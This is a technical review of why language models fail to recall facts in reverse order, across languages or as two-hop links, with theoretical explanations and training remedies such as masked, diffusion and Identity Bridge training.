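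With enough examples, a model can learn to go from a name to "even" or "odd" without writing the month, but it needs far more examples than a rule about 12 months should require. Comparing two of the 100 subjects of study is much harder to learn this way. Allen-Zhu and Li write that models barely beat chance at it even after 2.5 million practice examples, but a larger network in their own results scored 69.7 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for guessing. On the exact difference in rank between two subjects, the same network scored 1.2 per cent, where guessing gives 1. Their conclusion that models cannot manipulate stored facts efficiently without writing them down still holds, but it would be wrong to say that models cannot do it at all.

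The bottom row of the table shows a limit of verbalized recall. Models that wrote down the days before comparing them got only 80.0 per cent of the comparisons right, mainly because they wrote the correct day only 69.0 per cent of the time. The day follows the month in the biographies, so recalling the day alone means skipping the part of the date that comes before it, as recalling the year alone does. Writing out the full date would probably have worked better.

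GPT-4 had the same difficulty with real people in 2023. Allen-Zhu and Li took 4,779 people from Wikipedia whose birthdays GPT-4 gave correctly 99 per cent of the time and asked it for a plain yes or no on whether each was born in an even month. It was right 50.7 per cent of the time. When asked which of two people was born earlier, it scored 81.6 per cent for pairs from any period but only 52.3 per cent for pairs born between 1900 and 1910, where always giving the more common answer would have scored 54.5 per cent. The model could probably order most pairs using a rough estimate of when each person lived, which doesn't help when both were born in the same decade.

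GPT-4 could tell whether two small numbers in its prompt had an even sum without writing the sum out, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle. In Allen-Zhu and Li's printed examples, it also answered correctly after writing out the birth dates. They report that GPT-4o and Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B still failed on such questions in October 2024 when answering directly, and that they later found the same with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7. A model that reasons before answering will usually write the date down without being told to, so this weakness now appears mainly when a user or developer switches reasoning off.

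### Two facts in a chain

In the question about even months, a name leads to a month, and the month leads to the answer. Researchers call a question two-hop if it gives only A and answering it requires linking two stored facts, A to B and B to C.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments that used invented facts, so that a model could not have memorised the combined answer. When both facts were invented and the model learned them through fine-tuning, it could not combine them without writing out its reasoning. In another experiment, only the A-to-B fact was invented, and the model already knew the B-to-C fact from its original training, such as that Martin Odersky created the programming language Scala. Across 17 datasets of this kind, models recalled the invented facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the natural ones about 65 per cent of the time.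 Their accuracy on the two-hop questions was clearly above chance without written reasoning.

So a model can sometimes link two facts without writing out its reasoning, even if it fails to do so with two invented facts. The researchers found this surprising, and they raise the possibility that networks represent facts from original training differently from facts learned in fine-tuning.

A model that writes B down no longer has to link the two facts silently, as in the earlier example of Barrington and Lisbon. For instance, once it has written that someone's favourite programming language is Scala, it only has to recall who created Scala. If the two recalls are independent, a model with the average scores above would get both steps right about 64 per cent of the time (0.99 × 0.65). Most of its errors would come from natural facts that it could not recall even when asked directly.

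This works only if the model can get from A to B. To say where the director of "A Journey Through Time" was born, the model must first recall Barrington's name from the title, which is a strict reversal. It would fail at that step even if it could easily recall her birthplace from her name.

### Facts learned in another language

Translating a question changes nearly every word of the cue. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gives the example of a model that recalled in Arabic that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia, but could not recall it in English or Swahili.

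Training on English does not guarantee that a fact will be available in another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that continued training an English model on Persian text while blocking other routes to the answers, such as loose associations with places. A fact carried over only if it was strongly represented in the English data, and sometimes not even then. This fits with *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), which attributes most of the variation in recall to how often a fact appears in the training data. Translation can also help recall within a single language. When Allen-Zhu and Li added French versions to a dataset with one biography per person, accuracy on the test questions rose to about 40 per cent.

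Whether a written trace can help depends on which step of recall fails. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) proposes that multilingual models first retrieve a fact in English and then translate it in their later layers. Sometimes a model forms the right English answer internally but outputs a wrong one in the other language. It could then write down the English answer and translate that. If the English answer never forms, restating the question in English might bring it out, provided the model translates the names correctly. A written trace cannot help if the model cannot recall the fact in any language.

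### The line before

Language models have trouble recalling the line before a given one, much as people who know a song by heart often have to sing it from the top to find the previous line. Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 one line from each of 233 famous pairs of lines in Chinese poems. It supplied the following line 66.5 per cent of the time and the preceding line 7.3 per cent of the time.

Another experiment removed one character from each of 2,244 common four-character idioms. GPT-4 restored the missing character 17.6 per cent of the time when it was the first, 36.1 per cent when it was the second, 76.7 per cent when it was the third and 90.6 per cent when it was the fourth. The model could see the other three characters each time, so the difference was how many of them came before the gap.

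Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, looked for a way round the problem. GPT-4 kept giving the wrong line when asked what comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". Several other models also failed on this kind of question, even when prompted to reason step by step or by elimination. Nwadike and colleagues then told the model to write out the lines surrounding the given line first, and then pick out the preceding line from what it had written. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, this worked on every text in a collection of 50 well-known songs, rhymes, poems and speeches. *RECALL* illustrates the failure of ordinary prompts mainly with the anthem, so the size of the improvement across the collection is unclear.

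The two-step prompt succeeds because it lets the model recite forwards instead of recalling the text backwards. If the model can identify the anthem from the given line, and then recall a line from earlier in the text, it can recite from there until it reaches the line it needs. Step-by-step reasoning about the given line does not help unless it leads to such a recitation.

Nwadike and colleagues propose, more specifically, that phrases that recur in a text, such as its title, lead the model from a later part back to an earlier one. They demonstrated this with a tiny network trained on 100 sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. Given 264, the network produced 79, which had followed it in training, and then 155, which had followed the first 79. It thus recovered a number that came before 264 in the sequence. When three different numbers could follow the repeated one, the network picked the right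 one about a third of the time, so a repeated phrase may narrow the possible answers without identifying the correct one. The tests on large models do not distinguish this mechanism from simply reciting the text from the beginning.

A model can recall a line by reciting the text before it only if it has an earlier place to start and the recitation is short enough to stay accurate. A nursery rhyme meets both conditions, but to recall a sentence in the middle of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model would have to recite half the novel or find a nearer place to start.

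The table summarizes these failures. The word "should" marks an answer inferred from the explanation of the failure, not from a direct test described above.

| Failure | Example | Does writing facts out repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned a fact in only one wording and order | It can continue a biography but cannot name the person's employer | It should, if the model recites the biography from its start and so restores the words that came before the employer |
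| The fact stands late in a document | It answers from the opening of an article but not from the end | It should, for the same reason, though a longer recitation leaves more room for error |
| The question wants only the end of a sequence | It gives a full birth date but not the year alone | Yes, because the month and day cue the year |
| The question wants facts in an unfamiliar order | It cannot give the city of work before the employer | Yes, because the employer cues the city and the model can rearrange them afterwards |
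| The question wants a function of a fact | It knows a birthday but not whether the month is even | Yes, if the model can recall the attribute it has to write |
| The question links two facts | It cannot name the creator of someone's favourite programming language | It should, if the question cues the linking fact, but not if that step is a strict reversal |
| The question is in another language | It recalls an artist's country in Arabic but not in English | It should in some cases, if the model can recall the fact in one language and translate it |
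| The question wants the preceding line | It cannot give the line before one in an anthem | Yes for short, famous texts, because the model can recite forwards from an earlier line |

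## Theories of the one-way link and the training that reverses it

A model can find the line before a given one in a famous text by reciting from an earlier point. A strict reversal has no earlier point to start from, and in the experiments with planted facts, giving the model the description did not make the right name more probable. This happens because of how next-token training changes a model's weights, which can be worked out exactly by hand in a small enough model. Real networks share weights between facts, so learning a fact from A to B could in principle also strengthen the link from B to A. Researchers disagree about why this so rarely happens and what kind of training would change it.

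### A lookup table

Suppose a model reads one token and predicts the next from a table of scores. W[x, y] is the score of token y after token x, and each row of the table gives a set of probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp W[x, y] / Σᵥ exp W[x, v].

Training on "A then B" lowers the loss L = −log P(B | A). The derivatives of this loss are

- ∂L/∂W[A, B] = P(B | A) − 1
- ∂L/∂W[A, v] = P(v | A) for every other token v
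- ∂L/∂W[x, v] = 0 for every row x other than A.

A training step of size η therefore adds η(1 − P(B | A)) to the score of B in row A, lowers the other scores in that row, and leaves the rest of the table unchanged. The reverse probability P(A | B) depends only on row B, so it doesn't change.

With four tokens and all scores at zero, every probability starts at 25 per cent. One step with η = 1 raises P(B | A) to 47.5 per cent, and a second raises it to 64.6 per cent. More steps bring it arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, while P(A | B) stays at 25 per cent.

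The table also explains why written reasoning can repair some recall failures but not others. If another document teaches "B then C", a model that first writes B can use row B to reach C. But writing more tokens does not help the model reach A, because it only changes which row the model uses, and neither document gives A a high score in any row.

### Shared weights

Reversal is impossible in the lookup table by construction, because each score is a separate number. Hanlin Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed a model in which all pairs of tokens share the same weights. Each token has a fixed vector of d numbers, and the score of y after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a single d × d matrix. A training step on "x then y" adds ηx(y − m)ᵀ to Θ, where m is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their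 current probabilities after x. Multiplying this out gives the change in each direction:

- score of y after x: η (x·x) ((y − m)·y)
- score of x after y: η (x·y) ((y − m)·x).

The token vectors have length about 1 and point in random directions. The product x·x is therefore about 1, while x·y is close to zero, typically about ±0.03 when d is 1,000. Early in training, the forward score rises by nearly η and the reverse score changes by roughly a thousandth of that.

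Zhu and colleagues extend this to the whole course of training. They prove that, for any ε between 0 and 1 and a large enough d, it is very likely that at every time t

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε,

where L is the training loss and L_rev the loss on the reverse question. If ε is 0.01, the reverse loss is still at least 93 per cent of its starting value when the training loss has fallen to a thousandth of its own. The training data in this theorem include every other pair in both orders, so the result matches the failure of Berglund and colleagues' two-way examples to help with one-way facts.

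They reach a similar conclusion for a one-layer transformer. Transformers, the network design behind almost all current language models, use a mechanism called attention to set how much each token in the text affects a prediction. The proofs show that sharing weights is not enough to produce a two-way link, but they rely on simplifying assumptions, such as fixed token vectors in the model above, and do not cover a full-size network whose vectors change during training.

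Training that always strengthened both directions could damage a model's grammar. Zhu and colleagues point out that a symmetric loss applied to "John is tall" could teach a model to write "tall is John". A useful remedy has to teach the reversed fact in grammatical sentences.

### Which words the model predicts from which

The probability that A and B occur together can be split in two ways:

P(A, B) = P(A) P(B | A) = P(B) P(A | B).

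The joint probability of A and B can be written as the probability of A times that of B given A, or as the probability of B times that of A given B. The two are equal, but a model trained on text with A first is trained only on the first. It can fit that text perfectly and still assign any probability to A after B, because no position in the training data tests it. Ouail Kitouni and colleagues called this the factorization curse in a 2024 paper, after the way training splits, or factorizes, the probability of a text. If the problem lies in which tokens a model predicts from which others, as they argue, then training on more varied predictions should help.

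Researchers can measure whether training on one sentence helps a model answer another question by comparing their gradients, the lists of derivatives that determine how training changes the weights. To a first approximation, a small training step on the forward sentence changes the loss on the reverse question by −η times the inner product of the two gradients, where η is the learning rate. In the lookup table, the gradients are nonzero in different rows, so their inner product is zero.

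Roger Grosse and colleagues used a related calculation in 2023 to estimate the influence of training documents. An influence function combines the gradients of a training document and an output, with a correction for the shape of the loss, to estimate how the output would change if the document had counted for slightly more in training. Grosse and colleagues found that a document has almost no influence when its key phrases come in the opposite order, which is the large-model counterpart of the lookup table's zero.

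### Knowing that a son has a father

A model might also fail at reversal because it has not learned what inverse words mean. If it does not know that "son" is the counterpart of "father", it cannot use a sentence about one to answer a question about the other. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Yihua Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated this possibility from the effect of word order. They trained small models from scratch on invented families, with many examples of inverse pairs such as father and son, and of symmetric relations such as friendship. For a separate set of people, the text gave only one direction, as in "A is the father of B".

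After training on "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" requires the model to use the inverse relation but keeps the names in the same order. With suitable amounts of data, the models answered more than 95 per cent of such questions correctly. Accuracy was far lower on "Who is the father of B?", which repeats the relation word from the training sentence but reverses the order of the names. The gap between the two name orders was about as large for symmetric relations, which have no inverse word to learn.

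The models had therefore learned the rule and could apply it, but they could not produce the first name from the second. A model reasoning in writing may thus explain how fathers relate to sons and still be unable to write the name it needs. The evidence comes from small models and mostly from single training runs. The researchers did not test whether the same gap appears in models already trained on ordinary text.

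### Names and the things they stand for

A transformer can learn to reverse facts under the right conditions, so order is not the full explanation. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) first replaced names with learnable vectors, one for each invented entity and relation, so that the network read and predicted entities directly instead of spelling them out in tokens. They trained it on both directions of every fact about one group of entities and on one randomly chosen direction of each fact about another group, then tested it on the missing directions.

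In Wang and Sun's tests, standard transformers did well on reversals, with mean reciprocal ranks from 0.81 to 0.975 across networks of different depths and training sets of different sizes. This measure averages a score for each question, which is 1 when the right answer comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. Wang and Sun then gave each entity a unique two-token name, like a first name and surname, and trained the networks to predict the tokens. Accuracy on reversals was then 0.0 per cent at every depth.

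The successful networks had an advantage over a model that has read one sentence about Daphne Barrington, because they had been trained to predict most of the test entities, though not from the partner used in the test. Each entity took part in facts under six pairs of relations, in randomly chosen directions, so most test entities were also the answers to other training facts.

Wang and Sun trace the failure with names to what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, which is how a brain or network ties scattered information to a single thing. They suggest two causes, one of which they call inconsistency. A transformer's lower layers form its representation of a person it is reading about, its upper layers form its representation of a person it is about to name, and ordinary training may never connect the two.

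The other proposed cause, entanglement, is that people with similar names interfere with each other during learning. If a and b are the network's vectors for two people, and α and β are the patterns of internal activity that produce them, a training step changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b.

The last term comes from the other person. It is zero only if the two patterns do not overlap, which is unlikely for two people who share a surname.

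To test these ideas, Wang and Sun changed the network. One version predicted the internal representation of the next entity instead of its name, which forced the two roles to share a representation. This version learned to reverse facts, but it did worse as the network got deeper and as more entities shared each first name or surname. With 20 entities sharing each name, performance in deeper networks dropped almost to zero. Adding a memory layer that kept the names apart improved the results greatly, but widening the network helped only a little. The memory layer did not help a standard transformer that still predicted names.

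These results make it hard to argue that transformers cannot represent or learn a reversible fact. However, they do not provide a ready fix, because the researchers had to tell the network where to find each entity's representation. They also designed the memory layer assuming that each name belongs to exactly one entity, but real text has synonyms, nicknames and people who share a full name.

### Putting the reverse order into the text

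The most direct remedy is to train on text in which B comes first. In the lookup table, training on "B then A" raises the score of A in row B, which is what is needed to answer the reverse question. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues proposed an automatic way to do this, called reverse training. The model trains on each text forwards and also on a reversed copy that keeps chosen pieces, such as names, intact so that it doesn't learn to write "Daphne Barrington" as "Barrington Daphne".

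Rewriting documents in natural language has the same effect without producing backward sentences. In the study of invented families, each person also had a job, and the training text stated it both ways, as in "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A". Yihua Zhu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two directions on questions about jobs, although the same models showed a large gap on facts about relatives stated in only one direction. Lampinen and colleagues' success with added restatements is consistent with this.

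Both remedies teach the model the second direction by adding it to the training text, so a fact that nobody rewrites remains one-way. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) note in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that adding reversed text can distort the statistics of the language or require someone to write paraphrases by hand. Having a model write the paraphrases removes most of the manual work, but the model must still select which of the many possible questions about a document to write restatements for.

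### Predicting hidden words

Other remedies keep the same training documents but change what the model predicts. The autoregressive models behind most chatbots predict each token only from those before it. A masked language model fills in hidden tokens in a sentence, using the words on both sides. Given "[hidden] is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", it has to predict Barrington's name using the film's title. A masked diffusion model trains in a similar way, with anything from a few tokens to all of them hidden, and it generates text by starting from blanks and filling them in over several steps.

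An autoregressive model can also train on hidden words. Its training text shows a sentence with the director's name missing, then the complete sentence, so the model has read the film's title before it has to write the director's name.

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared these methods on invented facts. Most of the facts appeared in both directions, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one. Ordinary next-token training scored close to zero on reverse questions. The table gives the other methods' scores and the results when the researchers never hid the source, their term for the entity that comes first in the forward fact.

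| Invented facts | Masked language model | Next-token training with gapped copies | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts, models trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities, including Daphne Barrington | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The lower two rows compare BERT-Large, a masked model with 340 million parameters, with Google's Gemma 3, which has 4 billion, so the gap between the columns may reflect more than the training method. The last column shows more clearly that seeing the words on both sides did not help at all unless the model sometimes had to work out the source.

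This explains why masked training produces the right prediction but not why it works on a question in a different order. The gapped sentence puts the name before the title, while a reverse question puts the title first. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, found an answer in how a transformer uses position. In a one-layer model, the support that a visible token B gives to a hidden token A is

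α × Y[A, B].

Y[A, B] is a stored number for how strongly B suggests A, and α is the attention weight on B when the model fills in the gap. In most modern designs, position affects α but not Y. Training with A hidden in the forward sentence raises Y[A, B], and the model uses the same number to answer the reverse question as long as α is large enough. Ordinary next-token training on "A is B" instead raises Y[B, A], which the model does not use to answer the reverse question.

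Jeon and colleagues tested this by training one-layer models only on sequences in which a lowercase letter came before its capital. When the capital came first, the diffusion model supplied the lowercase letter between 34 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on sequence length, while an autoregressive model scored zero. Changing only how the network encoded position had a large effect on reverse accuracy. For ten-token sequences, accuracy was 11.5 per cent when position altered the stored information, 43.1 per cent with the method most current models use, and 99.8 per cent with a method that only adds a fixed adjustment for distance to the attention scores.

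They also fine-tuned LLaDA, a large diffusion model, on one direction of facts about parents and children. The probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily but stayed below the forward probability. The forward and reverse gradients overlapped positively throughout, whereas their overlap is zero in the lookup table. But the theory covers only one layer, and its result for the usual position encoding depends on a statistical assumption that nobody has established for real models.

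### What counts as a prediction target

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude from results like those in the last column of the table that reversal requires training in which the source is a prediction target. More precisely, the model seems to need to predict the source after seeing B, with no copy of the source available. Ordinary training makes the model predict "Daphne Barrington", but only before it has seen the film. In the version of the gapped training that never hid the source, the model had to write the source in the complete sentence, but it could copy the name from the gapped version, and reverse accuracy was zero.

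In a further experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on forward facts but never hid B, so the model always had B as input for predicting other words and never had to predict B itself. It scored zero even on the forward question, which asked for B after A.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the successful models had stored each fact once, in a form they could recall in either direction. They compared the network's internal activity just before it answered the forward question with its activity for the reverse question. The two patterns were far apart, and for the autoregressive model trained with gaps, a simple classifier could not tell whether a step from a fact led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the models had stored a separate entry for each direction.

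This is weaker evidence than the zeros in the table. The distances are averaged over 20 facts, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the network might convert one direction into the other in a more complicated way. Jeon and colleagues' account is also compatible with separate entries, because hiding A and hiding B train different numbers, Y[A, B] and Y[B, A], and masked training fills in both. Only the link from B to A transfers between word orders.

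### Writing a fact into a diffusion model

A diffusion model that can read in both directions might be expected to recall a new fact in both directions too. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, tested this by inserting facts into two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and then asking reverse questions. They inserted the facts by knowledge editing, which changes selected weights directly instead of training the whole model on text.

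| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward direction only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions, one wording each | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, varied partly hidden versions | 63.2% | 83.6% |

After the forward edit, both models completed the edited statement correctly about 95 per cent of the time, but the edit made no difference to the reverse questions. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that a model may be able to express a link that a question does not reach. In these models, the first layer combines the visible name with the wording of the relation, and the next few layers use the combination to look up the fact. A reverse question uses a different name and wording, so it produces a different combination. On average, reverse questions activated an edit to LLaDA at only 8 per cent of full strength when the researchers had written just the forward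 direction, and at 56 per cent once they had added the reverse.

Forward edits did improve scores on a separate set of reverse questions that asked for a judgement, by 8 points in LLaDA and 14 in Dream. As with the multiple-choice tests on celebrities, a model may answer correctly when the question supplies more of the reversed fact, even if it cannot produce the missing name.

This result seems to conflict with Jeon and colleagues' finding that forward training raises the probability of reverse answers in LLaDA. The results probably differ because random masking sometimes hides the first name and makes the model recover it from the second, while a forward edit adds only the link that the researchers choose. A model that reads in both directions can learn the reverse link, but something in training still has to create it.

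### The Identity Bridge

One recent method gets an autoregressive model to reverse facts without training it on any reversed text. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added training sentences that link an entity to itself, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which solution the model learns.

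A simplified version with one couple shows how. Let the rows of a matrix stand for the person in the question and the columns for the person in the answer, with Alice first and Bob second. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a high score in the top right corner. The reverse score, t, is in the bottom left, and nothing in the data fixes its value:

- forward fact only: rows (0, 1) and (t, 0)
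- forward fact and identities: rows (1, 1) and (t, 1).

When a network stores such a matrix as the product of two others, gradient descent tends towards a solution with a small nuclear norm, a measure that is low when a few simple patterns account for the whole matrix. For the first matrix, the nuclear norm is 1 + |t|, which is smallest when t = 0, so the network learns no reverse link. For the second, which includes the identities, the norm is √(4 + (1 − t)²) for any t up to 1 and is smallest when t = 1, so the matrix with the smallest norm that fits the data includes the reverse fact.

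Ma and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a one-layer transformer with many pairs and explicit relations. They assume that the network already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". This is a strong assumption, although they argue that ordinary training produces something close to that representation.

In practice, success depended on the wording of the bridge sentences added to the training data. When a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was fine-tuned on 100 invented marriages, adding the obvious bridge, "The name of Alice is Alice", never produced correct reversals. The model answered about 50 per cent of the reverse questions correctly when the training data instead included "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", "The name of Bob is Bob" and six repetitions of each forward fact. It answered none correctly after training on the forward facts alone. Results were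 about the same for facts about parents and children.

The successful sentence has Alice's name as the answer to a question that mentions Alice, so the model never has to produce her name from Bob's. On a strict reading, this contradicts the claim that a model must be trained to predict the source from the target. But the model learns from the other sentences that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both have the name Bob. If it comes to represent the two phrases similarly, then it has been trained to produce "Alice" from a representation very like Bob's, and the prediction-target condition would still hold in a looser form. The failure of the obvious bridge fits this reading, since that sentence also has Alice's name as its answer but contains nothing that resembles Bob.

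The method's accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when one-token numbers replaced the names, but only 10 per cent for three-token names, and many full names are longer. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, and ranged from 12 to 55 per cent across the values tried. The model also partly learned a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. Ma and colleagues have shown that an autoregressive model can learn a reverse link it was never directly taught, but only by training it on sentences that people almost never write.

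### Is the curse inherent in autoregressive models?

*DiffER*, a 2026 paper on diffusion models, presents two competing explanations for the reversal curse. The curse may be a basic limit on how models generalize relations or a by-product of autoregressive training.

 Most explanations of the curse come from work on autoregressive models alone, so they cannot settle the matter by themselves.

The experiments rule out the strongest version of the claim that the one-way link is inherent to autoregressive models. Such a model can store a link from B to A and use it, as the questions about jobs show, and the Identity Bridge can create this link without reversed text. Yihua Zhu and colleagues blame left-to-right generation, but their own results count against that wording. The models that answered questions about jobs equally well in both directions also generated text from left to right, but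 the words in their training text were in a different order.

There is much stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that ordinary next-token training does little or nothing to create the reverse link when a fact appears in only one order. Proofs for simple models, influence estimates for large ones and near-zero scores on planted facts all support it. Adding examples of other facts in both orders does not change this result, except in Wang and Sun's networks, which did not have to spell out names.

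The evidence that the training objective causes the reversal curse comes from models that predict hidden words. Yihua Zhu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on their invented families and found almost no gap between the two directions, with reverse questions scoring about 4 points higher on average. They treat this as a qualitative result because their training method for diffusion models was still immature. This result and Jeon and colleagues' experiments suggest that training a model to predict hidden words can remove most of the gap, at least in small models. The editing results show that this objective works by training the reverse link, and that the ability to read in both directions does not by itself give a model that link.

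For current autoregressive models, the question for each fact is therefore whether anything in training required the model to produce A from B, or from something it represents in much the same way. The later stages of training may make this less likely for some text, because developers often train chat models on example conversations but compute the loss only on the answers. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to respond to the text in the prompts without learning to produce it.

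## Experiments that let a model reason before answering a reverse question

Most of the experiments with planted facts made the model answer at once. They show which links training had put into the weights, but a model with no link from B to A might still find A by reasoning. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model. They taught it invented facts, trained it to reason about them in writing, and asked questions that no training document answered. Reasoning helped a great deal when a chain of other facts led to the answer, but much less with strict reversals, where the model seems to have succeeded by guessing names and checking them.

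### Three stages of training

Chaudhry and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on documents containing the new facts, then trained it on a handful of example reasoning traces. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a trace and an answer, and traces that end in correct answers become more probable. Ma and Hewitt found that the same kind of training improves recall of ordinary facts, which suggests that models do not, by default, reason about their own memories as well as they could.

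The example traces affect how to read the results. Chaudhry and colleagues generated them with a long prompt that makes each trace cover one person or thing at a time and include only recalled facts in which that person or thing is the grammatical subject. If the question is who did B, the trace can include the fact that B is related to C while covering B, but not the fact that A did B. The trace follows such links from the question until they run out. If they do not reach the answer, it goes through other people or things one by one and lists recalled facts about each.

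So the examples never showed a fact being recalled in reverse, and the model did not have to discover generate-and-verify because the examples already demonstrated it. The prompt also specified that each trace include several confident mistakes, followed by corrections, to imitate a person who sometimes misremembers.

### Nonsense animals and two sets of facts

One of the two datasets was a simplified version of the hierarchy that Lampinen and colleagues built from invented words. It had 50 copies of a 7-category tree, each with its own names, which gave 350 categories and 7,140 training documents. Chaudhry and colleagues used 10 questions about these facts for the example traces and 974 for reinforcement learning.

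They then built a second set of the same size, with different names and, for five of the seven categories, a different kind of property. The model read these documents only in the first stage, and they were not used in the example traces or reinforcement learning. The second set tests whether the model had learned to reason about any stored fact or only about the ones it had practised on. Questions about each set began with a different short prefix, which kept the model from writing out facts from the second set during reinforcement learning, where a reward might have strengthened them.

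Many of the questions had several correct answers, so the researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the model's answers that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct answers that it gives):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a question has six correct answers and a model gives four answers, three of them correct, the model's precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.6.

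Chaudhry and colleagues compared reasoning with three alternatives. The first was a model that learned the documents and answered without reasoning. The second was a model that also learned restatements and inferences added to the documents, as in earlier work by Lampinen and colleagues. Both models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so that this training alone would not give the reasoning model an advantage. The third alternative was to put the documents in the prompt.

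### Questions that a chain of facts can answer

The test questions differed in what the model would have to do to answer them. The examples below replace the invented words with ordinary ones, and the middle example only illustrates how a detour could work.

| Kind of question | What the documents state | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogism | Dogs are a type of mammal. Mammals are warm-blooded. | Dogs are warm-blooded. |
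| Reversal with a detour | Dogs are a type of mammal. Mammals include carnivores. Carnivores include dogs. | Mammals include dogs. |
| Strict reversal | Dogs are a type of mammal. | Mammals include dogs. |

In the syllogism, "dogs" cues "mammal" and "mammal" cues "warm-blooded", so every step follows the order of a training sentence. The detour also follows training order, going from mammals to carnivores to dogs without using the sentence that the question reverses. The strict reversal has the same answer as the detour, but nothing in the documents leads from mammals to dogs.

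Reasoning consistently beat both fine-tuned alternatives, with the clearest gains on questions that required several steps. Taking the best of several reasoning samples often did as well as having the documents in the prompt. The gains carried over to the second set of facts, where the added restatements did not help. A restatement supplies the missing direction only for the fact it restates, whereas a model that has learned to follow links from one fact to the next can also do so with new facts. The second set had the same tree shape and kinds of question as the first, so the experiment shows transfer to new facts but not to very different problems.

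On strict reversals, the reasoning model scored well below the model that could read the documents. The theory of one-way links predicts roughly this divide between strict reversals and other questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's near-zero scores for inverse search also came from strict reversals.

### Sixteen attempts at a celebrity's name

The other dataset was Berglund and colleagues' 120 invented celebrities. The model learned 60 of them with the name first, 30 with the description first and 30 in both orders. For the name-first people, a question that asks for the name is a strict reversal. Chaudhry and colleagues used 30 of these people for reinforcement learning and tested the model on the other 30. They left out the comparison with added restatements, because restating these facts in reverse would have given away the answers.

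They asked for the exact name and allowed up to 16 attempts, counting a question as solved if any attempt was correct. The model that answered without reasoning solved no questions, even with all its attempts. This was worse than picking one of the 120 names at random each time, which would solve about 12.5 per cent of questions within 16 attempts. As in the earlier experiments, the model may have kept giving names that it had learned to write after descriptions.

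The reasoning model solved more of the questions when given more attempts, but its single-attempt score was low, and with any number of attempts it did worse than a model with the facts in its prompt. Only the single-attempt score matters to a user, because the other scores depend on a grader who already knows the answer and can pick out the correct attempt.

### A trace that finds the free-diver

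Chaudhry and colleagues print one successful trace in full. The model has to name the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It starts with Cassidy Hammond, recalls that Hammond was the architect of a floating city, and rejects Hammond because that does not fit a free-diver. It does the same with a hoverboard racer, a novelist and the first person to walk on Mars. After rejecting 22 people, it comes to Dominic Mullins, recalls that he swam with the Kraken and accepts him.

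The model then considers five new people. One is Theodore Sterling, another record-breaking free-diver. The model rejects him because it recalls that he reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench but recalls nothing about a Kraken. It then returns to Mullins and gives his name as the answer.

Every step here goes from a name to a description, the order in which the model learned the facts about the people it was tested on. The model uses the description in the question only for comparison with what it recalls.

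The trace also shows that the recalled descriptions are unreliable. It attributes the same series of detective novels to two people and the discovery of the same ancient city to two archaeologists. Each description in Berglund and colleagues' data belongs to only one person, so at least two of these attributions must be false. The model corrects a third mix-up, about who founded a chain of restaurants, but not these two. They don't affect the answer because the question isn't about a novelist or an archaeologist. An error that linked the Kraken to the wrong person would have produced a wrong answer.

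Some of the unreliability may come from the example traces, which deliberately included false statements. Reinforcement learning should discourage mistakes that lead to wrong answers, but it should do little to remove harmless ones.

### Getting the right name onto the list

Generate-and-verify works only if the model has some chance of proposing the right name and can tell it from the wrong ones. To help the model propose the right name, Chaudhry and colleagues added 120 examples to its training documents. In each, the model had to write a name drawn at random from the 120 names, with no description before it.

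These examples contain nothing about who did what, so they do not reveal the reverse facts. They make the model more likely to produce the names in general, but no more likely to do so after the right description than after any other. In terms of the prediction-target condition, the model learned to write "Dominic Mullins", but not in response to the Kraken.

GPT-3 gave the correct names a probability of about 1 in 35,000, so a hundred guesses at that rate would almost never include the right one. If the model instead picked each guess from 120 names with equal probability, a hundred guesses would include the right one about 57 per cent of the time, and more often if it avoided repeating itself.

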